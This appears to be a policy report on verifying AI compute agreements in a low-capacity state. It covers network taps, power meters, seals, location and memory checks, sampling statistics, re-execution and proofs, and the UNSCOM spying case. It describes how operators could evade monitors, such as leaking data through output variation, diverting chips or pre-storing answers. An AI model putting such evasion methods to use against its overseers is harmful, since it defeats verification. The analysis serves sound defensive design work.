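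The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. A model can answer the same question slightly differently each time, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, which could carry hidden data. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. State C's cluster would need about 23 days at the same rate per chip. Making answers exactly repeatable would stop most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that developers can do this with little loss of speed.

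The design also assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. In state C, local guards or resident inspectors would have to make sure that no one adds another cable or a radio transmitter. Even a perfect edge tap would only make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, not prevent the computation itself.

A supply programme has another reason to be careful with the gateway, which is that all traffic passes through it. A fault, or anyone who gained control of it, could cut the chips behind it off from their customers. Cankaya puts the revenue of one busy 256-chip unit at $100,000 a day, so a gateway could give somebody coercive control even though its designers gave it no enforcement function. One remedy would be a bypass that the operator can open in an emergency and that alerts the verifier at once. A passive splitter at the edge couldn't cut the chips off, since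 it only diverts some light, but it also can't clean up headers or timing.

### Power meters and other sensors

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and compares the total with the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe several signs of a large undeclared workload. The declared work may seem to run too slowly, the chips may use more power than that work requires, or the detailed pattern of the readings may not match it. Power readings don't identify the model or the data, so the verifier still needs re-execution to test whether the declarations are true.

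The main weakness of these devices is precision. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target for the company's 18-month test project of estimating computing from power with an error of no more than 10% on H100s, which has not yet been demonstrated. The equipment includes a small control board for each server, which starts before the server does, checks the software on the server's components and signs its power readings.

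For state C, 10% of the cluster is 2,000 chips. If the error always ran in the operator's favour, the power meters could miss that much computing. At the speeds assumed earlier, 2,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations in about five months and a cap of 10²⁴ in about two weeks. Power meters alone could therefore support an agreement with a high cap but not one with a low cap. Baker and colleagues similarly consider added devices in general most suitable where a small fraction of undeclared computing doesn't matter, which probably means the early years of an agreement.

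More sensors reduce the error but add work. State C would need 20,000 to cover every chip, or 2,500 to cover every eight-chip server. State B's electricity company could easily read the power meters for B's 500 chips, but interpreting the readings is difficult because an analyst has to know how much power each kind of AI work should use on that particular cluster. The recipient could install and maintain the meters and leave the analysis to an international team. Engineers have not yet developed good models of the expected power use, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

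### Cameras and seals

Cameras and seals record whether anyone has moved the chips or interfered with the other devices. A seal shows damage if someone opens the box it protects. Neither device shows what a chip computes, so Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement to the six layers. Still, five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras, while four include network taps or other added devices that check chip activity.

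Everything else in Cankaya's overview depends on physical security. Guards and cameras watch the perimeter, the monitoring devices' cables, and everyone who enters and whatever equipment they touch. Inspectors periodically examine a random sample of splitters and seals, since a broken seal is useful only if somebody checks it. Cankaya doesn't expect any seal to give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so people have to guard the devices for as long as they are in use.

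Security cameras are the most mature equipment in the package. Data centres already have them, and the IAEA has long used tamper-evident ones. State C could supply most of the labour, including guards to patrol the site and technicians to replace failed cameras. The verifier would need a way to trust these workers, since the host government would employ them. Cankaya suggests teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another.

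The IAEA also checks buildings while they are under construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room or pipe. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. A host with no electronics laboratory could do these checks well, because they need building inspectors and accurate plans. The checks have to happen early, which is another reason for a state to report a planned cluster when it approves the building.

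### Location checks

A location check estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

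distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so if the signed answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. With several servers in different places, the verifier can draw a circle around each to mark the chip's maximum distance, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

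Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server works better for large countries than for small ones. A 600-kilometre circle around a server in the middle of Brazil lies entirely inside Brazil, but around a server in a small state it could take in several neighbouring countries. To show that a chip is within 50 kilometres, the server must receive a signed answer within a third of a millisecond, and routers or the signing may take longer than that. A small state would need a server very close to the data centre, perhaps in the same city. Otherwise the check can show that the chips haven't gone to another continent, but not which side of a border they are on.

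Another limit is that the check locates the chip's secret key, so the result is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. The check also gives no information about what the chip is doing, or about chips that never answer. But the recipient has little to do beyond keeping the chips connected and perhaps housing a server. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, which regular checks could keep up to date between visits. Lucid's testbed is required to detect when somebody moves GPUs without permission, but this too is still a target.

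Timing can also test what a computer has in its memory. In a memory challenge, the verifier requests a random piece of data that the machine should be holding. Retrieving it from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds. The verifier can confirm that no room remains for an undeclared model by filling the machine with random data and then testing samples of it. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which reports early experiments on H200 chips, estimates that a full wipe of one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would take about 24 hours, mostly because of the disks. Leaving out the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes. Few operators would accept losing a day often, so full wipes suit occasional inspections better than routine monitoring.

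### Inside the chip or added to it

AI chips could record their own use instead of relying on added devices. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, a chip would sign certificates stating, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a training run used particular code and data. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, would stop the operator from deleting certificates or never making them. Open-source software already provides a limited version of these certificates.

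Built-in reporting could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because the chip has direct access to the code and data that taps and sensors can only infer from outside. It also reaches the copper links inside a rack, which taps mostly can't, and it requires no installation, which helps a recipient with few engineers.

The argument against relying on the chips themselves is that today's chips are probably not secure enough. Companies design AI chips mainly for speed, and the same chip would both do the work and produce the record of it. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses disclosed in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD features. Manufacturers can sometimes fix faults in a chip's software, but not in its circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would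 cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

Added devices avoid much of this because their designers can put security ahead of speed. They can be simple, come from separate suppliers, and work with chips that are already installed. Cankaya advises the field to give very low priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Added devices are less precise, however, and add equipment that must be maintained. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such devices can cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

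Few researchers treat built-in mechanisms and added devices as a strict choice. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, four proposals include both and none includes only one. But the two approaches can interfere with each other. Nvidia is gradually encrypting the traffic between its chips, in some cases with keys that even the data centre's owner can't read. A tap on such a link would record data that nobody could later check. Most AI chips don't encrypt this traffic yet, and an agreement could require operators to leave tapped links unencrypted or to keep the keys.

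Built-in features require less work from a recipient with few engineers, but simple added devices are easier for it to check. State C couldn't examine the security circuits of a modern GPU, so it would have to trust the manufacturer, which is probably based in the supplier's country or a rival's. A visiting expert can inspect a glass splitter with a microscope. C's own technicians could unplug an added device and send it to a laboratory, and its government could have the device removed if the agreement ended, which is impossible with a feature inside a chip.

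The best first package for state C is therefore a tap at the building's edge, cameras and seals to protect it, and power meters on the servers. Location checks can be added where the chips already support them, as long as no important finding depends on them alone. C would need guards, an electrician, and a few technicians who can swap a failed unit for a sealed spare. The tap is the least certain part, because a passive splitter leaves gaps and the gateway that would close them exists only as a design. This package would suit a cap of 10²⁵ operations better than one of 10²⁴. If negotiators lowered the cap, C would need either taps between its chips or newer chips with better security. Replacing 20,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $600 million.

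## Checking the records without handing over AI chips

The devices in state C's first package can record what happens in the data centre, but none can run an AI model. Even the FPGAs in the network taps, of which C would need about 15 at the ratios used earlier, only hash traffic. A government that seized the whole package would gain almost no computing power.

Checking the records requires a different kind of machine, because re-running the recorded computations at a useful speed takes AI chips. A cluster that can run the operator's model for an inspector can also run models for military use, so the evaluation environment is the part of the programme most likely to add military capability.

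### From a hash to a verdict

Cankaya's system overview proposes an evaluation environment of three small clusters, possibly just three server racks in all. They would stand inside the operator's data centre, cut off from every network except a few monitored links. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same data but use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The invented contract summary from state C would go through these steps:

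1. The verifier picks a hash at random and sends it in over a one-way fibre link. The operator monitors the link to make sure nothing travels back.
2. The operator supplies the plaintext behind the hash, including the contract and the summary, with the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the plaintext to confirm that it is the original, then runs the declared model on the contract.
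4. Each cluster compares its result with the recorded summary. Software then applies the rules of the agreement, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If these match, one short message goes to both parties. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

The verifier never reads the contract or the summary. Because the operator keeps the plaintext, the verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so anyone who cheats would have to anticipate what that software might find.

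A check can fail even when the plaintext is present and unaltered. If the rerun gives a different result, investigators have to find out whether the operator lied or something broke. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating. A dishonest cluster could disagree on purpose to signal one bit of information, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

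Some disputes may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor could read selected records in a sealed facility and report only yes or no. Because the assessor would remember what they read, they might have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company.

One precedent from arms control is CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. But a radiation reading is far simpler than a language model, and engineers still have to develop the small secured clusters that Baker and colleagues call for.

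### Getting the same answer twice

An honest rerun may not match the record, because AI chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds them depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together. These rounding differences could let someone send hidden data out in the AI's answers.

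Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs can match exactly without slowing the chips down. The tests ran unmodified software on rented Nvidia GPUs, typically with texts of 10,000 tokens. Runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip model, model weights, split of the model across chips, software versions, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

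Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on ordinary processors (CPUs). It reproduced the intermediate results of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, bit for bit, including 71 million values in one test of the model's attention step. A supply programme could therefore use exact re-execution without any AI chips. But the program covers only Nvidia hardware, and it doesn't yet cover training or the mixture-of-experts models that most leading developers use, in which only part of the model handles each token. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so an operator under a training cap would have to use existing repeatable alternatives.

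Another solution is to avoid rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that uses whole numbers and gives bit-identical results on CPUs and GPUs. The operator would have to run the whole-number version for its customers too, or the rerun would check a different model from the one they used.

### How many records to check

Suppose an operator has hidden n violating workloads among its records, and the verifier checks each record with probability p. One violation escapes with probability 1 − p. If the selections are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is:

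chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of detecting a violation depends on how many violations the verifier can expect to draw, which is the share of records in violation (p) times the number of records sampled (n). One expected violation gives a 63% chance of detection, three give 95%, and five give 99.3%. If p is 0.1%, these correspond to samples of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 records.

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which records are selected. Hash commitments help because the operator has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses among them. The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If a check recognises only half of them, p is effectively halved, and the chance of catching one of 1,000 violations drops from 63% to 39%. The chance may be lower still if the operator disguises every violation in the same way, because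 a disguise that gets past the software once may get past it every time.

Having each record cover less time makes detection more likely without requiring more computing. State C's cluster would need about two weeks to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. If each record covers an hour, the run leaves 336 records, and a 0.1% sample has a 29% chance of including at least one of them. If each record covers a minute, the run leaves 20,160 records, and a 0.1% sample is practically certain to include one. But to re-run one minute of training, the clusters need the state of the model at the start of that minute, so the operator would have to save it far more often or be able to reconstruct it.

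### How large the cluster has to be

The simplest way to size the evaluation environment is to multiply the number of monitored chips by the fraction of work sampled, the number of parties with their own machines, and an allowance for slower running. For state C, with two parties:

20,000 chips × 0.1% × 2 parties × 2 for slowdown = 80 chips

A 1% sample would need 800. The slowdown of two is an assumption. The totals become 120 and 1,200 with a third party's machines, as in Cankaya's design.

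This method makes the evaluation cluster grow with the data centre, which is often unnecessary. The chance of catching an operator that falsifies a given share of its records depends on how many records the verifier checks, not on how many exist. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks a day give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of the records are false. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, these checks take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. One H100 could perform them in under three hours at the speed assumed earlier, but the model would need several chips to fit in memory. One eight-chip server for each party, or 16 to 24 chips in total, would probably be enough.

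The right size therefore depends on the rule. To reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations within a year, the operator in state C would have to divert about 800 chips, or 4% of the cluster. If it hid their use with false records, 100 random checks over the year would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it declared the chips idle instead, re-execution couldn't catch the diversion because there would be no false records to find, and power meters with an error of 10% might miss it too.

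A ban on particular uses is much harder to check. State C's chips could answer about 1.7 billion requests a day, a figure scaled down from an estimate in Cankaya's overview that assumes a fairly small model. If 1,000 of those requests broke the rules, 3,200 checks would have a 0.2% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 63% would take 1.7 million checks a day. Only a ban of this kind justifies a cluster of 80 or 800 chips, so negotiators who add such a ban are also deciding how much computing power the programme has to find a location for.

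### What 80 or 800 chips could do

Small clusters can run large models. Anthropic's engineers ran Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, on eight H100 chips, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anyone can download that model. At eight chips per copy, 80 chips could run ten copies and 800 could run a hundred.

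The same tests imply that each H100 processed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, mostly reading text rather than writing it. At that rate, 80 chips could read 55 to 70 billion tokens a day. An intelligence service could use them to sort and translate tens of millions of intercepted messages a day, at about 1,000 tokens each. Military staff could also use the cluster to write software, search for weaknesses in an opponent's networks, or adapt a model to secret documents. These figures measure volume, and the military value would depend on the model and the people using it.

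Training is less of a concern. At the speed assumed earlier, 80 H100s would need about a year to reach the lowest proposed cap, 10²⁴ operations, but 800 would need only 36 days. The larger cluster would exceed state B's stock of 500 chips and would need its own licence under Miotti's proposal. Both clusters are well below what Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale, which is thousands of chips running for several months.

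The same 80 chips would matter more in state A than in state C. State C already has 20,000 AI chips on its territory, so they would add only 0.4%, and a government willing to seize them could seize the others as well. State A has no other AI chips. It could already rent as much capacity abroad, but a cloud company could monitor its use or cut it off. With a cluster of its own, A's army could work in secret and without depending on a foreign provider.

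### Using chips that are already on the site

The easiest way to avoid adding chips is to use some of those already in the data centre being checked. Setting aside 80 of state C's chips would reduce the operator's capacity by 0.4%, and setting aside 800 would reduce it by 4%. No one would gain computing power, and the records would stay in the building.

The verifier then has to get reliable results from chips it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes dividing the work between a small trusted computer and an untrusted AI chip. The trusted computer sends the chip the recorded input but withholds the recorded answer, so the chip can't fake a match. The trusted computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. The supplier would ship only the small computers, which are far too weak to run a large model.

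Withholding the answer protects less when the suspect supplies the chips. A cheating operator would know which records it had falsified and could store those few thousand answers on the chips in advance, using only a few megabytes. The inspectors would therefore have to wipe the chips' memory and attached storage first and keep them isolated afterwards. The arrangement is still a draft, but Cankaya expects most of the equipment to be available off the shelf, except perhaps the trusted computers, which may need custom FPGAs.

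### A data centre on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues instead propose bringing the records to a jointly guarded, neutral data centre in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the site. A low-capacity jurisdiction could use such a centre without building anything of its own.

This weakens confidentiality because the operator has to send its records abroad, although in encrypted form. Cankaya's design requires even encrypted secrets to stay on site. But secrets could leak from each additional evaluation room, and a programme serving thirty countries might find one heavily guarded building easier to protect than thirty small rooms.

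Harack and colleagues argue that the host state would gain little diplomatic or military power, especially if several centres in different countries could replace one another. The argument is convincing about diplomatic leverage, because a host that threatened to close its centre would only lose the work to another centre. But they acknowledge that the host could still seize the chips. A centre serving many countries would also hold many more chips than one evaluation room. The best host is therefore a neutral state that already has a large stock of AI chips, because seizing a few hundred more would add little to its capability. This probably excludes most of the states the programme is meant to help from hosting.

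Construction could begin immediately, but Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of the security problems. They think AI verification in general depends on whether such centres succeed.

### Supplier custody and limits on the hardware

If the supplier keeps the evaluation cluster in its own country, the recipient gains no computing power. But the operator's records then go to the supplier's territory, where the supplier has the best chance of stealing them. Few operators would agree to this if the supplier were a rival of their home country.

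The supplier could instead keep custody of the chips inside state C, in a room guarded like an embassy, but C could still take the room by force. Inspectors would reduce that risk by bringing a rack for a few weeks and then taking it home. The rack should have no disks, because the operator will want proof that its secrets aren't leaving with the rack, and disks take much longer to wipe than memory. Suitable racks are on sale today, but the safeguards around them still need development.

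Limiting what the cluster can do is hard because it needs enough memory and speed to run the operator's largest model, and those features also make it useful to an army. The trusted computers could accept only programs that both parties have signed. That would work while inspectors are present, but someone who seized the AI chips could connect them to a different computer.

Slow memory would be a more durable limit. A checker already has the whole recorded text, so it can load the model one part at a time and apply each part to every token at once. Generating new text requires going through the entire model again for each token. A cluster that loads its model slowly would therefore still check records well but generate text slowly. It could also still sort intercepted messages, because that mostly involves reading text.

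The strictest option is to supply no AI chips and re-run the records on CPUs. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would need about three large server CPUs, or at least ten times as many if the CPUs must also imitate a GPU's rounding. Thirty such CPUs have less combined peak speed than one H100, so the recipient would gain almost nothing of military value. This advantage shrinks as the work grows. Based on Cankaya's figures, ten times as many checks on much longer texts would need at least 2,750 CPUs, with the combined peak speed of about 75 H100s. The method also depends on a program that has so far reproduced only a small model.

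### Proofs instead of re-execution

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the secret values used in it. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer being checked, the operator then produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the answer. The operator's own chips do the heavy computation, and the checker needs only an ordinary computer, so no one has to supply the checker with AI chips.

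Proofs were very slow to generate until recently. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, processes about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100. Help Net Security reports that this still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and one CPU thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

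Proving only a sample of the answers keeps this overhead manageable. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs a day for texts of 1,024 tokens. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the answers were false. Even state A could check all the proofs, since this would take only three CPU threads.

But FlashProve can't yet replace the evaluation environment. The checker needs both the question and the answer, so the method protects the operator's weights but would expose the customer's contract. To keep the contract secret, the proof would have to refer to the tap's hash instead of the text. According to Infobae, FlashProve handles only texts of up to 1,024 tokens and doesn't cover answers that involve random choices, as most chatbot answers do. By default, each proof confirms only the next token after a text, not a whole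 reply.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that covers whole replies, including the random choices, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

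Both systems also prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, not the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, although versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. The proofs would cover the answers customers received only if the operator served them the whole-number version.

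Proofs made without any AI chips are much further from practical use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a proof for a model with 70 billion parameters, made entirely on CPUs. The proof covered a context of at most eight tokens, and the reported times imply about 13 hours of work. Proofs of training are also immature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources they need by adding up measurements of single operations rather than proving a complete training run. For now, the most realistic use is to show which version of a model is running. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* considered this feasible with current methods.

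| Remedy | Who gains capability | Cost in confidentiality | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already on the site | Nobody | Low: records stay in the building | Draft design |
| Neutral data centre | The host, if it seizes the chips | Medium: encrypted records go abroad | Building could start, but security problems remain |
| Supplier custody abroad | The supplier, through intelligence | High | Hardware exists, safeguards don't |
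| CPUs only | The recipient, but very little if checks are few | Low if the CPUs are on site | Tested on one small model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody | Weights stay secret, but today's checker sees the text | Working prototypes with short texts |

For state C under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the best choice is to set aside one or two of the operator's own servers and supply only the small trusted computers. The verifier could add proofs for particular models as the technology improves, starting with those whose weights are public. State A could receive the verdicts from C and check any proofs on a computer it already owns, but A would still have to rely on someone else to build and inspect the trusted computers in C.

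## Preventing the equipment from being used for spying

State C would be letting outsiders' devices into a building that holds other people's confidential data. The network taps would receive readable traffic, and the evaluation environment would open customers' records. The supplier could use this access to spy on the operator or on state C itself. State C's government could use it to spy on its own citizens or on the foreign companies that rent chips there. Spying by the supplier and spying by the government need different remedies, which can conflict. For example, if C's officials are allowed to open the devices to look for a supplier's hidden circuits, they may also be able to reach customers' data.

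### Hidden antennas in Iraq

The best-known case of spying through inspection equipment comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. From 1993 UNSCOM put cameras in Iraqi factories and laboratories, and the network eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first the cameras recorded on tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

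Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, found that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas inside the relays and placed some of the relays near important points in Iraq's military communications network. Iraqi commanders sent messages from hilltop to hilltop in narrow microwave beams, which are hard for aircraft and satellites to intercept. The antennas picked up ordinary messages to infantry and armoured units that had little to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, about the operation, but not the Swedish and Australian diplomats who led the commission in turn.

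The US government did not confirm this story, which rests on classified documents and anonymous officials, but it did confirm a separate operation. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts of the messages that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. According to press reports, the information helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said in an article archived by Global Policy Forum that the United States took control of the UN's eavesdropping in April 1998 and had largely automated it by July.

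Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted that the relays could have contained hidden antennas. He argued that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. But US spokesmen, who had earlier denied placing covert agents in UNSCOM, declined to repeat the denial when Gellman asked. If Gellman's account is right, Iraq had physical access to the relays and still missed the antennas. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but they couldn't identify the source.

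An upgrade that improved the inspections created the opportunity, and repeated maintenance visits gave the operatives cover. An AI agreement could create the same opportunity by replacing recorded evidence with a live link. State C's taps don't always need a live link, because the verifier may not check a hash until months later. A sealed recorder could hold the hashes until inspectors collected them, but the verifier would then need another way to tell when the tap produced each hash.

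### What the spying cost the inspections

The revelations didn't end the inspections, because Iraq had already banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left in December, just before the bombing, and the most damaging press reports appeared over the next three months. But the reports made Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were gathering intelligence credible. Arms Control Today judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, adds that the UN Secretary-General and both UNSCOM chairmen feared damage to the verification of future arms control agreements.

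The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but inspectors did not return until late 2002. The United States lost information as well. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) quotes a report in which the CIA admitted that it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programmes without access on the ground. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* dates Iraq's banned missile work to 1999 to 2002, when the inspectors were away. The spying caused only part of this loss, since Iraq also wanted to escape sanctions and the Security Council was divided.

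The new commission, UNMOVIC, had stricter rules. Governments could give it intelligence but could expect none in return, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked directly for the UN, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM its staff. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, while UNSCOM had started without a formal budget and had to accept what a few governments offered. UNMOVIC concluded that an inspection agency must be independent and look independent, and that borrowed equipment casts doubt on both.

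A programme that accepted free network taps from one great power would have the same weakness as UNSCOM. An international agency with its own budget could choose its suppliers, and state C would have more reason to believe that the agency's technicians worked only for the agency. But even an honest agency can't vouch for equipment it doesn't understand, and UNSCOM's chairmen apparently didn't know about the antennas.

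### Limiting what a device can send out

War on the Rocks proposes a technical standard called "filterability", which is the inspected party's ability to verify what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed. This standard doesn't depend on trusting the inspectors. It is still unproven that anyone can achieve this for AI chips against a hostile state. The most detailed attempt, Cankaya's system overview, is a draft design.

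Cankaya would begin with fixed-function taps that hash traffic without interpreting it. Such a tap runs no software, so nobody can use an update to give it a new task, such as looking for a minister's name. A tap built on an FPGA can be reconfigured, however, so the parties would have to lock its configuration and guard the connection through which a technician could change it.

A fixed-function tap might still contain a hidden circuit. To guard against this, the operator checks its own copy of the tap's output. The traffic fully determines the correct hashes, so when the operator recomputes them, an extra or altered bit shows up as a mismatch. This is a strong reason to let the tap send only hashes. If it also sent error messages or temperature readings, the operator couldn't predict them exactly, and a hidden circuit could use them to carry data.

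A malicious tap might hide signals in the light itself by slightly varying its laser's wavelength or slightly delaying some hashes, and the operator's recomputation would miss this. In Cankaya's design, the operator's own equipment receives the light, converts it into an electrical signal and retransmits it with its own laser, in batches or at random times. Because the verifier may then suspect the operator of changing the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap, which compares it with the original.

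The verifier's requests enter the evaluation environment through a data diode, a one-way link built from simple hardware. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. Splitters along the link let the operator check for light travelling the wrong way. Cankaya sets a stricter standard for the evaluation environment than for the operator's servers, because the verifier's programmable computers work there on customer data and on the models themselves. A leak of even one bit could tell a spy whether a particular company's name appears in a contract.

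Processors from rival suppliers can also check each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that passes all data through two processors, each designed and made by a different bloc. The device might lock if their outputs differ. Each processor blocks the other's back doors, so a country that belongs to neither bloc can trust the pair as long as the blocs don't collude.

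This arrangement costs more, and the part that compares the outputs needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Locking the device also creates a risk that either bloc could stop it by making its own processor give wrong answers. In state C, a mismatch should raise an alarm without affecting the operator's traffic.

These measures protect the fibres, but the equipment in Iraq worked by radio. Cankaya's design includes sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound from the operator's servers. State C would want the same sensors for the monitoring devices, and it could require metal enclosures that block radio signals. Genuine hashes also reveal a little about how busy the site is, because a tap that produces one hash for every hundred packets produces more when traffic is higher. Sending the hashes in daily batches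 would hide the hourly pattern but not the daily total.

### Which checks state C could do itself

A low-capacity recipient could check the simple optical parts but not the chips:

| Safeguard | What someone has to do | Could state C do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive splitters | Examine the glass and confirm that no electronics are attached | Yes, with a microscope and some training |
| One-way links | Confirm that the receiving end has no laser, and watch for light going backwards | Yes, with a fibre technician |
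| Copy of all output | Recompute the hashes from the recorded traffic | No: the operator holds the traffic |
| Re-sending the signal | Supply and run transceivers that the operator trusts | No: this depends on the operator |
| Fixed-function logic | Confirm that the chip contains only the agreed circuits | No |
| Devices from rival suppliers | Judge whether the suppliers might collude | Yes, but this is a political judgement |

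State C's government can't check the hashes because it doesn't have the traffic. To an outsider, an encrypted copy of a stolen document looks just as random as a hash. The government has to rely on the operator, here a foreign cloud company, to check them. If the company and the supplier come from the same country, nobody independent is checking. But the tap would then add little danger, because a company willing to help a spy could already copy its customers' data over its own internet connection. Output checking works best when the operator and the supplier have opposing interests.

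The chips are a harder problem. Cankaya treats every processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. State C makes no chips, so by this rule it can trust none. Even a good laboratory can miss a hidden flaw. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts electricity. Because this adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, the sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

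Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust, but each side still depends on a processor of its own. State C has none, so it has to rely on other countries' laboratories, or on other countries distrusting each other too much to collude.

### Gaining trust without a chip laboratory

Aarne and Petrie's proposals for overseeing the production of FlexHEG processors are a useful starting point. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposed security processor that would accompany an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about how the chip is used. Representatives of the major blocs would watch the production line, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Inspectors would then examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, including by taking detailed images of the chip. By the same formula as for sampling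 records, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

The sampling protects a small recipient much less. State C needs about 15 FPGAs for its taps, or perhaps 20 with spares. A supplier spying on state C would need to compromise only those 20, and inspecting one device in 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of picking any of them.

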